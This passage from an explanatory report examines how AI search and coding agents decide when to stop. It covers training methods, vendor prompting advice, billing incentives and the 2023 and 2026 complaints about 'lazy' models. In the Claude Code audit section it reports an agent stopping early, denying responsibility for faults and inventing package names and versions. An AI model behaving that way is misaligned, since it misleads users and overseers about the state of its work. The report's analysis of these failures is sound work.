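Xie and colleagues propose measuring efficiency by the cost per correct response:

total cost / number of correct responses

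The cost is the number of tokens the model writes, plus 0.25 for each token it reads and 500 for each search. This metric is useful for spotting waste but would make a poor training target. Search raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on answerable questions from 57.5% to 71.7%, but it also raised the cost per correct response from 176 to 828. An agent trained to minimize this cost would do best by not searching, even if the user highly valued the extra correct answers.

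### Teaching by contrast

A search penalty discourages a model from searching further, but it doesn't teach the model to recognize when it has enough evidence. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach this with pairs of nearly identical cases, one where stopping is right and one where it is wrong. They tested the method on medical diagnosis and mathematics, not web search.

In the medical task, one model asks a simulated patient questions and another gives the diagnosis. CaRT trains a third model, which only decides after each reply whether to continue the conversation. The training data came from 1,233 diagnosis problems, with GPT-4o playing both doctor and patient. At each point in a conversation, Llama 3.1 8B attempted the diagnosis repeatedly, and its success rate indicated the usefulness of the information gathered so far.

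To build a pair, Liu, Qu and colleagues looked for a question and reply that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. They labeled the conversation ending with that reply "terminate". They then replaced only the last question and reply with another exchange that left the success rate below 30%, and labeled this version "continue". In an invented example, the original ends with the patient saying that the attacks start suddenly and pass within minutes, while the altered version ends with a reply about a relative's diabetes.

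Finally, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of why the evidence in each version was or wasn't enough. The trained model learned to write such an explanation before giving its decision.

Both versions have the same number of turns, so the model can't infer the correct label from the turn count. In the mathematics pairs, however, the "continue" example is an earlier point in the same solution, so it is always shorter than its partner, and the model could infer the label from length.

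The comparisons included the untrained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the same model trained on an equal number of randomly chosen examples without pairs or explanations. Each model was also compared with a rule that stopped after the same average number of questions, regardless of what the patient had said, so a model could beat the rule only by choosing well when to stop.

CaRT beat its fixed rule by the widest margin, while the other two models did about as well as theirs. On 200 dermatology cases unlike the training problems, CaRT's advantage was smaller, and the other two models did worse than a fixed rule. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, CaRT was more accurate than the other two models and wrote fewer tokens.

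In another test, models had to distinguish conversations that contained enough information from altered versions that did not. The untrained model was right 56.7% of the time, and training on pairs raised this to 84.9%. Adding the explanations lowered it to 66.3%. Liu, Qu and colleagues still argue that explanations help the model generalize. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states, and its accuracy on held-out conversations was 77.4% for the model trained with explanations and 64.5% for the one trained without them. But only about 31 conversations were held out, so the difference is about four conversations. The improvement in stopping on the main medical and mathematical tests is a stronger argument for the explanations.

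### Do models just count turns?

Liu, Qu and colleagues designed the pairs to prevent models from relying on superficial cues such as conversation length. Their evidence that models do this comes from three sample conversations, in which the model trained on random examples became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, regardless of what the patient had revealed. The untrained model seldom stopped, however long the conversation was.

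In this experiment, ordinary training introduced the habit of counting turns. A likely reason is that later points in a conversation more often contain enough information, so length is a fairly good guide to the label. Three conversations are thin evidence for a general claim, but the model's failure to outperform asking a fixed number of questions also supports it. Turn-counting is also consistent with the weak link between evidence and answer timing that Shao and colleagues found in search agents.

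The paired examples are limited because they depend on one reply that suddenly makes the diagnosis clear. In the vaccination study, the agent adds countries one by one and no single page has that effect, so CaRT's method of finding a training example would have nothing to select until perhaps the last country.

The stopping standard is also the same for every patient. In a version with additional reinforcement learning, the model earned +1 for stopping when the diagnosis was at least 50% likely to be right, or for continuing when it was less likely, and −1 otherwise. The answer in the earlier checking example starts out 80% likely to be right, so by that standard it needs no checks. That suits the user with $5 at stake but not those with $50 or $1,000. The reward also favors continuing whenever the diagnosis is less than 50% likely to be right, even when no further question would help.

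### Messages that disappear during training

*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct an agent during training. A separate program estimates how useful each search was. It can insert a message telling the agent to stop if it keeps searching without benefit, or to search once more if it tries to answer too early. The program is active in 90% of practice runs at first, then 50%, then 20%, and finally none, so the finished agent has to work without it.

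The program calculates the utility of each search as

*U* = 0.5 × novelty + 0.5 × effectiveness

Novelty is 1 minus the average similarity between a new passage and the five earlier passages most like it. Effectiveness depends on how much the new evidence raises the model's probability of giving the right answer, measured by *S*, the average log-probability of the tokens in the known answer. An increase in *S* of 0.3 or less scores 0, an increase of 3 or more scores 1, and the score rises linearly in between.

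Suppose a passage has a novelty of 0.3 and raises *S* from −4 to −2.35. The rise of 1.65 gives an effectiveness of 0.5, so the utility is 0.4. If the same passage left *S* unchanged, the utility would be 0.15.

The "stop" message appears after two searches in a row with a utility below 0.2. The "continue" message appears when the agent tries to answer, its last two searches each had a utility of at least 0.3, and *S* is still −2 or lower (a probability of about 14% or less per token). An agent that ignores a message loses 0.2 from its reward.

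This utility only roughly approximates the value of information. A novelty above 0.4 is enough to keep the utility above 0.2, so an agent that keeps finding new but useless passages never gets the "stop" message. A page that rules out a wrong answer without making the right one more likely scores zero for effectiveness, though it may be exactly what the user needs. The formula also omits the resources a search uses and the harm from a wrong answer.

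The method also controls how much the agent reads. Each search first returns only titles and opening sentences. During training, the program guides the agent towards the passages most worth opening in full.

Xiong and colleagues removed each part in turn and tested a 3-billion-parameter model on the same seven question sets as *SAAS*. The scores are the share of answers that exactly match the reference, a stricter standard than the one in *SAAS*.

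| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.1% |
| Without "stop" and "continue" messages | 37.4% |
| Without control over reading | 35.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 32.8% |

The two middle figures are averages of the published scores for each question set. Xiong and colleagues instead report 38.0% and 36.4%, which don't match those scores. They also report 30.3% for a version with no control, but its seven scores are identical to published results for Search-R1, five from one version and two from another. The separate run of ordinary reinforcement learning, at 32.8%, is a safer baseline. By these figures, the stopping messages added 3.7 points and the control over reading added 6.1, so reading the right passages mattered more than stopping at the right time.

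### Using the right answer to judge a search

The program needs the right answer to compute *S*. It does this only during training, but developers can still train only on questions whose answers they have. Xiong and colleagues therefore tried a version that scores evidence by how much it changes the model's beliefs about the answer and how much it reduces uncertainty. This version scored 37.3%, below the full method but above Search-R1's 32.5%.

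Bad evidence can also change a model's beliefs and make it more certain. The planted documents in *DRNoise* made strong models switch to a wrong answer, and a model that became sure of that answer would score such a document highly. Without the known answer, the method depends much more on whether the sources are right.

In the same experiment, Xiong and colleagues ran a test similar to the one proposed earlier for premature stopping. They made the trained agent search once more after it had decided to answer. In a separate test, they removed its last search.

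| Measure | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Searches without control in training | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Searches with the full method | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Right when the agent chose when to stop | 53.3% | 40.2% |
| Right after one more search | 51.8% | 38.1% |
| Right without the last search | 40.1% | 29.4% |

The agent searched less on Natural Questions and more on HotpotQA, where answers usually require two facts. One more search made the results slightly worse on both. This is some of the best evidence that training can teach an agent to stop at the right time, at least on average. The agent may still have stopped too soon on some questions, since one more search could have corrected some answers while making a slightly larger number wrong.

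The effect of removing the last search is less informative because the last search was often the only one. Searches averaged only 1.6 per question on Natural Questions.

*SAAS* also improved accuracy on HotpotQA, but averaged 1.16 searches instead of 2.4. The two agents received different amounts of text after each search, so enough searches for one could be too few for the other. The additional control raised the training time for 1,000 steps from 3.6 to 4.7 days on eight processors, but the finished agent runs without it.

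### Why a relevance score is not a decision

The rule that another step must be worth the resources it uses also applies to Feng and colleagues' tool-selection software, which starts from a ranked list of tools. A relevance score indicates how likely a tool is to be useful, but not whether it is worth the resources it uses.

Suppose tool A has a 60% chance of adding 1 point of value and uses 6 units of resources, while tool B has a 40% chance and uses 2. If each unit subtracts 0.15 from the value, A loses 0.3 on average and B gains 0.1, so the agent should use B and skip A. No relevance cutoff can produce this choice, because any cutoff low enough to admit B also admits A.

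Even an agent that judges its evidence perfectly needs to estimate what another step could add before deciding whether to stop. For example, it might face two tasks, and in each one the tools selected so far are 60% likely to be enough. The next tool has a 30% chance of completing the set in the first task and a 1% chance in the second. If using that tool subtracts 0.12 from the payoff, adding it alone makes sense only in the first task.

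Feng and colleagues define the payoff *U* as 1 if the selected tools include everything the task requires and 0 otherwise, minus λ times their total cost. At each point in the ranking, they compare stopping with the best longer selection:

Δ = *U*(stop now) − highest *U* from any longer selection

The agent stops when the expected value of Δ is zero or more. Looking beyond the next tool matters when tools are useful only together. Suppose a task requires the first and third tools, and each tool carries a penalty of 1 unit, weighted by λ = 0.12. The payoffs after one, two and three tools are then −0.12, −0.24 and 0.64. The second tool lowers the payoff, but the agent continues under this rule because the third tool completes the required pair.

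Feng and colleagues trained their policy on tasks whose required tools they already knew, so they could calculate Δ exactly. The policy learned to use scores, costs and its position in the list to decide whether to stop, and training gave more weight to mistakes that would lose more payoff. The label somewhat favors adding tools because it assumes the policy will later stop at the point that is best in hindsight. A policy that can't see which tools are required won't always do that.

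On 67 retail tasks with equal tool costs and λ = 0.12, the policy's average payoff was 0.400, compared with 0.376 for a relevance cutoff, 0.352 for a cutoff on predicted sufficiency, and 0.277 for choosing the same number of tools for every task. Perfect hindsight would have yielded 0.513. The policy's advantage over the relevance cutoff was too small to rule out chance, which makes sense because relevance is a better guide when all tools cost the same.

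When costs varied, the policy did best on a set of 639 office tasks, scoring 0.660 against 0.644 for the best simple rule. It was practically tied with a fixed number of tools on telecom tasks and slightly behind a simple rule on 28 airline tasks. In the live retail test described earlier, agents succeeded on 67% of tasks with the selected tools and 58% with all seven, a difference that could also be due to chance. Leaving out one required tool cut success from 67% to 24%.

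The policy makes its choice before the agent uses any tool, so it can't react to a contradictory page or an empty result. This limits what the policy shows about web research, where agents get most of the information about whether to continue while they search.

### From short answers to open research

The trained habits carry over to some new questions. *SAAS* and Xiong and colleagues both trained agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and these agents also did well on most of the other five question sets. Gao and colleagues trained smaller agents on a local collection of documents and found that these agents could search the live web effectively. But all these tests used questions with short answers, and none shows that an agent stops at a better point when it writes an open-ended report.

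The gains probably would not carry over in full to open-ended reports, such as one on promising treatments for a disease. *SAAS* needs a correct attempt so that it can count the minimum number of searches, Xiong and colleagues' main method needs the probability of a known answer, and CaRT needs a moment when success suddenly becomes likely. Such a report has none of these.

Feng and colleagues also tested a payoff that gives credit for each required item instead of only for a complete set. With this payoff, a simpler version of their policy scored 0.226 on 495 tasks, compared with 0.216 for the best simple rule. Partial credit would suit the vaccination study better because each country found adds value, but a developer would still need complete lists for training.

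### Whose costs and stakes

None of these methods trains an agent on stakes that a user has stated. The developer or experimenter sets the penalties and the value of a right answer, and some objectives don't penalize searching.

| Method | Cost of continuing | Value of being right |
|---|---|---|
| SAAS | Charge α for searches it counts as unnecessary | The same for every question |
| CaRT | Discount in the stated objective, but no charge in the stopping labels | The same for every patient or problem |
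| Xiong and colleagues | No charge for an ordinary search | The same for every question |
| Feng and colleagues | Tool costs multiplied by λ | The same for every task, but λ can vary |

Feng and colleagues come closest with their adjustable λ, but in their experiments they chose its value themselves instead of taking it from a user's request.

Liu, Qu and colleagues built CaRT's pairs by changing the evidence in a conversation while keeping its length fixed. A developer could adapt this method to train agents directly to consider the user's stakes, using pairs with the same evidence but different stakes. In the checking example, after one clean check, the right label would be "stop" for a user who says an error would cost $5 and "check again" for one who says $50.

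## What developers tell their agents about when to stop

A developer can change when an agent stops without retraining it, by writing a stopping rule into the prompt or changing a setting. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish advice on this. OpenAI writes most of its advice for developers who build their own products on its models, so ChatGPT's hidden prompt may be different. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) covers the company's own Research feature, though Anthropic may have changed the prompts since. Neither company's advice is evidence of how models respond to a stopping rule, and in the experiment with broken search tools, some models ignored the one in their prompt.

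### Counting tool calls

The simplest rule is a fixed limit. For developers who want quick answers, OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes a sample prompt that usually limits the model to two tool calls. The prompt also includes an instruction to favor speed "even if it might not be fully correct", which makes it easier for the model to answer while still uncertain.

Two calls are too few for the vaccination study if the agent needs separate tables for population, life expectancy and immunization. But the same prompt lets the agent report its findings and open questions, then continue if the user agrees. This is sensible because the user knows better than the agent what a more complete answer is worth, but it works only if the agent notices that it needs more time.

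In Anthropic's system, a lead agent divides the work among subagents, which research different parts at the same time. The limits in the prompts depend on the type of question. Finding a simple fact calls for one agent making 3–10 tool calls. A direct comparison calls for two to four subagents making 10–15 calls each, or 20–60 in total. Complex research may use more than ten subagents.

Anthropic added these numbers because its agents were poor at judging how much effort a question needed. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and kept going after they had enough. The limits address this, but a question can be simple and still matter a great deal, such as one about a drug dose.

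### Agreement among results

Another sample prompt for GPT-5 tells the agent to stop gathering information once about 70% of the top results point to the same area. If the results conflict, the agent runs one more set of searches and then proceeds.

OpenAI wrote this prompt mainly for coding agents, where agreement helps show which part of the code to edit. Agreement is weaker evidence on the web. If seven of ten results give a country's immunization rate as 88%, all seven may have copied it from the same uncorrected table. The limit of one follow-up is also a problem, because if sources still conflict after the second set of searches, a third may be well worth running.

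### Checklists

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* offers a more detailed rule for ordinary questions. The agent starts with one broad search and answers if the top results contain enough support. It searches again only for one of five reasons:

- the results don't answer the main question
- a required fact or source is missing
- the user asked for a comparison or a complete list
- the agent must read a particular document
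- the answer would otherwise contain an important unsupported claim

Adding examples or improving the wording is not a good enough reason.

This rule should prevent many useless searches, but it depends on the agent noticing a gap. If the first search returns a snippet with the 88% figure, the agent has a cited answer, and nothing on the list would lead it to the later correction. For the vaccination study, the rule allows more searches but doesn't help the agent tell when its list is complete.

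OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* includes a sample prompt for long tasks that instructs the agent to work out how many items to expect where possible, keep track of those it has covered, and mark any it can't complete as blocked. If a search returns nothing or suspiciously little, the agent should try at least one or two other approaches before reporting that nothing exists. This would help when a country's 2023 immunization rate seems to be missing, although the agent could still stop before the search that would have found it.

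A checklist can also make an agent search too long. The sample research agent in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* may stop only when it has answered every part of the question, found enough sources for the main claims, and found concrete examples and useful related material. That agent writes long, detailed reports, so looking for examples makes more sense there than in GPT-5.5's ordinary question-answering. But a user who wanted only one fact would have to wait while the agent looked for material they didn't ask for.

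### Searching until the answer is unlikely to change

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI also suggests telling the agent to continue until more research is unlikely to change the answer. The research prompt for GPT-5.4 combines this rule with a checklist that tells the agent to list three to six sub-questions, search for each, follow one or two further leads and resolve contradictions.

This rule comes closest of these to a value-of-information test, because a search that can't change the answer seldom improves the user's decision. But it leaves out the stakes and doesn't define "unlikely". If "unlikely" means less than 5%, every user in the earlier checking example gets up to two checks, whether $5, $50 or $1,000 is at stake.

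OpenAI's other suggestion for GPT-5.2 is to continue until the marginal value of research drops. That value depends on the stakes, but a drop in it isn't a reason to stop. For the $50 user, the second check is worth less than half as much as the first, but still much more than it costs.

The agent also has to estimate for itself how likely further searching is to change its answer. If it has accepted a planted false answer, as agents often did in *DRNoise*, it will probably expect no change.

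In one of its sample prompts, OpenAI suggests telling GPT-5.4 to look further if it stops at the first plausible answer, and to run at least one check when safety or accuracy is critical. One check would lower the $1,000 user's expected cost from $200 to $81, and allowing up to six checks would lower it to about $6.

| Rule | Kind | Considers what another search could change? | Considers the stakes? |
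|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5: usually two calls at most | Fixed count | No | Only if the agent consults the user |
| Anthropic: number of calls by type of question | Fixed count | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5: about 70% of results agree | Convergence | Indirectly | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5: five reasons to search again | Checklist | Partly | Partly, by asking which claims are important |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4: sub-questions, then no likely change | Checklist and expected change | Yes | No |
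| OpenAI, GPT-5.2: no likely change in the answer | Expected change | Yes | No |

None of these rules compares the value of the next search with the resources it would use. The fixed counts limit the resources an agent can use, but the limit is the same whether the next search looks promising or useless.

### Instructions to keep going

OpenAI also publishes prompts that tell agents not to stop early. A sample prompt for GPT-5 tells the agent to continue until it is sure that it has solved the problem. A prompt in the guide *Using GPT-6* forbids settling for a partial solution to save time, effort or tokens. *Using GPT-6.2*, the newest of these guides, tells the agent to persist until the result fully satisfies the user's goal, and it has no separate rule for web searches.

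Taken literally, these instructions ignore cost. But they apply to all kinds of work, including coding, where a half-finished result may be useless. Developers also write them to correct particular habits in models. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question when it could make a reasonable assumption and continue.

An instruction that helps one model can cause problems with the next. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had told earlier models to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. GPT-5 already gathered information readily, and on small tasks the same instruction often made it search repeatedly for things it knew. Cursor softened the wording, and the model made better decisions about when to search. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* also recommends retesting the assumptions in a harness as models improve. The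 change from early-stopping prompts for GPT-5 to persistence prompts for GPT-6 is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI now wants agents to search more.

Some early stops come from the application rather than the prompt or the model's judgment. With GPT-5.4, an application can mistake a progress update for the final answer if it loses the label that distinguishes them. The agent then appears to have given up, but the fix is to preserve the label in the application.

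### Effort settings

Developers can also use an effort setting to control how much an agent searches. OpenAI says that in GPT-5 this setting affects both how much the model reasons and how readily it calls tools. By GPT-5.6, its values ranged from "none" to "max".

The default effort was medium for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and medium again for GPT-5.5. A developer who moved a research agent from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 without setting the effort would have gone from medium to none. OpenAI advised developers to explicitly match their old setting when they switched, and to start with medium or higher for research-heavy work on GPT-5.4.

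More effort doesn't necessarily make a model stop at a better point. OpenAI warns that higher effort in GPT-5.5 can cause unnecessary searching and worse answers if the stopping criteria are weak. For GPT-5.4, it recommends adding rules for completeness, checking and persistence before raising the effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* recommends lower effort, an explicit stopping condition and one quick self-check when a model takes too long over a simple request.

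Benchmark scores often come from the highest effort setting. *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026) sets effort to the maximum and allows 3 million tokens and up to 10,000 searches per request. The model has access to its token budget, so it can pace itself "instead of giving up early". These scores don't show how thorough the model is at a lower effort setting.

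But a large budget doesn't always lead to a long search. When asked which of four bank chief executives had served longest, Li's agent made 4 tool calls in one run and 11 in another, and answered correctly both times. Each call ran code that could contain several searches.

### What more searching costs

Anthropic reports that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. It concludes that a multi-agent system makes economic sense only for tasks valuable enough to cover its cost. This weighs value against cost, as a value-of-information analysis would, but for the choice of system rather than for each search.

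OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* similarly recommends pro mode for difficult tasks where a small improvement in quality would make a real difference to the outcome. In this mode, the model does extra work before answering, and the developer pays for the extra tokens.

Using more tokens often improves results. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. But BrowseComp questions are hard to answer without a long search, so the relationship is probably weaker for everyday requests.

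Li estimates that running a 900-question benchmark costs a few hundred dollars. At $300, each question costs about 33 cents. Compared with an answer that costs almost nothing, this research is worth paying for if it raises the chance of being right by more than 0.7 percentage points for the user who values a right answer at $50, or 6.7 points for the user who values it at $5. Li also estimates that a three-question demonstration costs a few dollars, which implies a higher cost per question, so the true thresholds could be a few times higher.

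Delay is a separate drawback. OpenAI says users notice how long the first text takes to appear, and suggests that the model begin long tasks with a short update. This makes the wait feel shorter without reducing it. With GPT-6.2, developers can get a discount by letting a request run in the background for up to two or eight hours. Each search then costs less, so a user who doesn't need the answer until tomorrow should want more searching.

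### Who pays for another search

None of these documents shows that a billing system influenced a stopping rule. But under a flat subscription, the provider has an incentive to limit searches, because the provider pays for each one while the user bears most of the harm from a wrong answer.

As an invented example, suppose each check costs the provider $1, the user has $50 at stake, and a wrong answer costs the provider an average of $5 in lost subscriptions. The first check is worth $6 to the user but only 60 cents to the provider, so the provider does best by running none. The user, who doesn't pay for the checks, would want at least three.

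Metered billing reverses the incentive. If the provider charges $1.25 for a check that costs it $1, it earns 25 cents each time, even when the check is almost certain to find nothing. At that price, the $50 user should want at most two checks, because the third is worth only $1.15.

A flat fee also gives users a reason to ask for more than their requests are worth. In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, thezvi suggests that people who want GPT-5.4-Pro, by far the most expensive model, should get it through their subscription. The provider can limit its costs with a quota on requests or by switching heavy users to a cheaper model. A quota limits the number of long searches without shortening them, but switching models can change the stopping rule, so the same question might get a thorough search early in the month and a brief one later.

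Competition should limit both problems, since users can leave a provider whose agents search too little or charge too much. But users often can't tell that an answer is incomplete, and the evidence from citations suggests few check. Businesses that build on these models are harder to underserve or overcharge because they can run their own tests.

This may explain why OpenAI publishes advice that reduces its revenue per task. In a sample of its internal tests with coding agents, shorter system prompts cut token use by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%, while scores rose by roughly 10–15%. OpenAI adds that fewer calls count as an improvement only if the answer is still good enough. The advice is some evidence that metered billing doesn't simply lead providers to encourage as much searching as they can charge for.

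When billing is metered, users' dislike of waiting discourages providers from over-searching. Under a flat fee, it gives them another reason to stop early, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a provider shortened its searches to please users or to save money.

Effort settings can help users who know how much effort their question deserves. With GPT-6, an application can raise the effort partway through a conversation, for example after the user explains that a mistake would be expensive. But in a product built on someone else's model, the developer usually chooses the effort and pays for it, and the user may not be able to change the setting. Even where users can change it, many will probably keep the default, which the provider can change for everyone at once, as Anthropic did in 2026.

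## Complaints about lazy models and what explains them

Users often call a model lazy when it leaves work unfinished. When many complain at once, they tend to suspect that the company has secretly weakened the model. Sometimes the company has changed a setting, but users may also be reacting to chance variation in the model's output, or expecting more from a model that hasn't changed. Two large waves of complaints, in 2023 and 2026, were about writing and coding, so they apply to web research only by analogy.

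### GPT-4 in late 2023

In the last weeks of 2023, many users of OpenAI's GPT-4 complained that it had stopped finishing its work. When they asked for a program, it might write an outline with comments marking the parts they had to fill in. When they gave it a long list to process, it might do the first few items and suggest that they do the others the same way. Most complaints were about unfinished writing rather than thin research. The model usually had the information it needed, so another search wouldn't have helped.

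OpenAI replied in December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not made it lazier on purpose. That rules out a later update as the cause, but not the November update itself, since users may have needed a few weeks to notice the change.

Some users suggested that the model was imitating a winter slowdown. ChatGPT's hidden instructions include the date, and the model might have learned from its training text that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 477 times with a date in May and 477 times with a date in December. The December answers were about 5% shorter on average, a statistically significant difference. But when Ian Arawjo, a researcher, tried to reproduce the result, he found no significant difference. Even if the effect was real, a 5% drop is too small to explain answers that left out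 most of a program.

In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said would complete tasks more thoroughly, and in February its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy. But the January version may not have solved the problem. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, tested it on tasks designed to provoke unfinished code and found it lazier than its predecessor.

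### An audit of Claude Code

The 2026 complaints, which concerned Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came with much more data. Claude Code reads files, runs commands and edits code. Reading the relevant files before an edit is roughly comparable to reading sources before answering a question, but a bad edit often fails a test, while an incomplete research answer may never cause a visible error.

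In April, a user posted a long audit of the agent as issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that a LinkedIn post connects the account to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The text also appears in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, under the name of a programmer, benvanik (2026), who says that Claude produced it from his own data. The audit covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April 2026.

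| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The agent made fewer reads and the user had to interrupt it more often, which suggests that it was skipping files it needed. Fewer reads alone could mean that the agent had become more efficient.

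The baseline is weak, though. The percentages imply that the agent made only about 1,200 edits in the first period, compared with about 15,000 in the last. The ratio of reads to edits was also unstable early on. It fell 71%, from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 6.3 the next week, and benvanik counts both weeks as good. That drop is about as large as the 70% drop from 6.6 to 2.0. The mix of tasks may affect the ratio as much as the agent's diligence does, since an agent starting on unfamiliar code has more to read.

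The user also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. This increase can't explain the mid-February drop in file reads, but it may have contributed to the later rise in interruptions.

The audit's evidence on early stopping comes from a small program that checked the agent's messages for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue", and made the agent keep working when it found one. The program triggered 173 times between 8 and 25 March, and never before then. But its author added each phrase after an incident, so the absence of earlier triggers may only mean that the program did not exist yet.

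Most of those 173 messages were not about stopping early. The audit labels 18 of them as premature stopping and 40 as asking for permission to continue. In the largest category, with 73 messages, the agent denied responsibility for a fault, for example by calling it an existing bug. The denial would sometimes have been true, and the program had no way to check. The five categories add up to only 149 of the 173 messages.

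### Anthropic's first replies

According to the audit, the decline coincided with a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Anthropic introduced the change gradually between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that it affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned. He added that when Claude analyzed the logs, it may have treated hidden reasoning as missing.

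Hiding the reasoning can't account for the whole finding. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, a string whose length had a 0.97 correlation with the length of the reasoning in 7,146 cases where both were visible. Based on these signatures, benvanik estimates that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February. All the reasoning was still visible then, so hiding it could not have caused the drop or created the appearance of one.

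Cherny acknowledged that two changes would have affected how much the model reasoned. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think, came with the Opus 4.6 model on 9 February. A lower default effort setting followed on 3 March, by his account, which is too late to explain a drop in February. Adaptive thinking and the new model itself both fit the timing better, because most of the audit's "good" period came before Opus 4.6 arrived.

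In a later reply to another user, bcherny gave more direct evidence against adaptive thinking. This user had sent five transcripts, all from sessions at high effort. Claude had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented a software version, part of a code identifier and a list of packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. The user tried this and still reported similar errors, but someone else reported a great improvement.

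Adaptive thinking is a stopping rule, since the model judges how much reasoning each turn needs. An agent that skips the reasoning may also skip looking something up, and Claude could probably have checked all three details it invented. This is the part of the Claude Code episode most similar to premature stopping in web research.

### What Anthropic found in April

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes. The underlying models and the service for outside developers were not at fault.

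Anthropic made the first change on 4 March, when it lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. But users complained. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. It later called the March change "the wrong tradeoff" and restored the higher default on 7 April.

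Outsiders also suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Cherny attributed the change to feedback that Claude was using too many tokens. Anthropic denied any link to a shortage of computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Less reasoning makes replies faster, makes users' limits last longer and lowers Anthropic's costs, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the change alone.

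The second change, which took effect on 26 March, was meant to make Claude Code delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. It repeated itself and chose odd tools. A research agent with the same fault might run the same search twice, or lose its reason for ruling out a source.

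Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The company described idle sessions as a corner case, but they are routine for some people. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) reported having 11 idle sessions open and estimated that he wrote more prompts in old sessions than in new ones.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more. It had found no problem in weeks of testing, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. In a research agent, such a limit might make thorough work look incomplete, because the agent could find ten relevant facts and report only four.

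A drop of that size is hard to notice. If it means three more failures per hundred tasks, someone who gives the agent ten tasks a day will see one extra failure about every three days. If the agent normally succeeds on 80% of tasks, a test would need roughly 3,000 tasks with each version of the prompt to detect the drop reliably.

### Comparing the audit with Anthropic's report

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the symptoms in the audit align closely with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates make this doubtful. The figure of 2.0 reads per edit covers 8 to 23 March, before the bug and the new instruction, so only the lower default effort could have contributed to it.

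Even that change came after most of the drop. The agent was already down to 2.8 and 3.2 reads per edit in the weeks of 16 and 23 February. The estimated length of its reasoning didn't fall after the change either, going from about 560 characters in the first days of March to 600 after 12 March. The new default would have affected these sessions only if they used it, and the audit doesn't give their effort setting.

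| Claim in the audit | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse | Confirmed for some users, from 4 March |
| Claude reasoned less | Confirmed for users on the default effort from 4 March, but the April report doesn't explain the drop in February |
| The decline came with the hiding of reasoning | Disputed, since Cherny says this changed only the display |
| Anthropic rationed reasoning when demand was high | Denied, but without published data |
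| Claude read fewer files before editing | Not addressed |
| Claude stopped too early | Not addressed |

The evidence that Anthropic rationed reasoning is weak. In the later part of the audit, Claude's estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter outside American working hours, although many users believed that Claude was worst during those hours. benvanik still suspects rationing because the length varied more from hour to hour than before, but his own workload had also changed by then, which could explain the greater variation.

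Anthropic's April report also does not mention adaptive thinking, although Cherny had said it was under investigation. Other complaints remain unexplained. Nolan quotes a research manager at Microsoft who found Claude sloppy even at maximum effort, so the default effort level does not explain his complaint. The bug could, if he had returned to idle sessions. InfoQ reports that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected.

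### Rising standards

Users may also complain more because they expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and choose one, call a tie or say that both are bad.

Chen and colleagues needed models that stayed the same, so they used only dated versions that companies describe as fixed and models whose published weights can't change. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They then measured how verdicts on the same pair of models changed over time.

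Their reasoning treats the voter as having a threshold *r*. If the answers have qualities *a* and *b*, the voter calls both bad when

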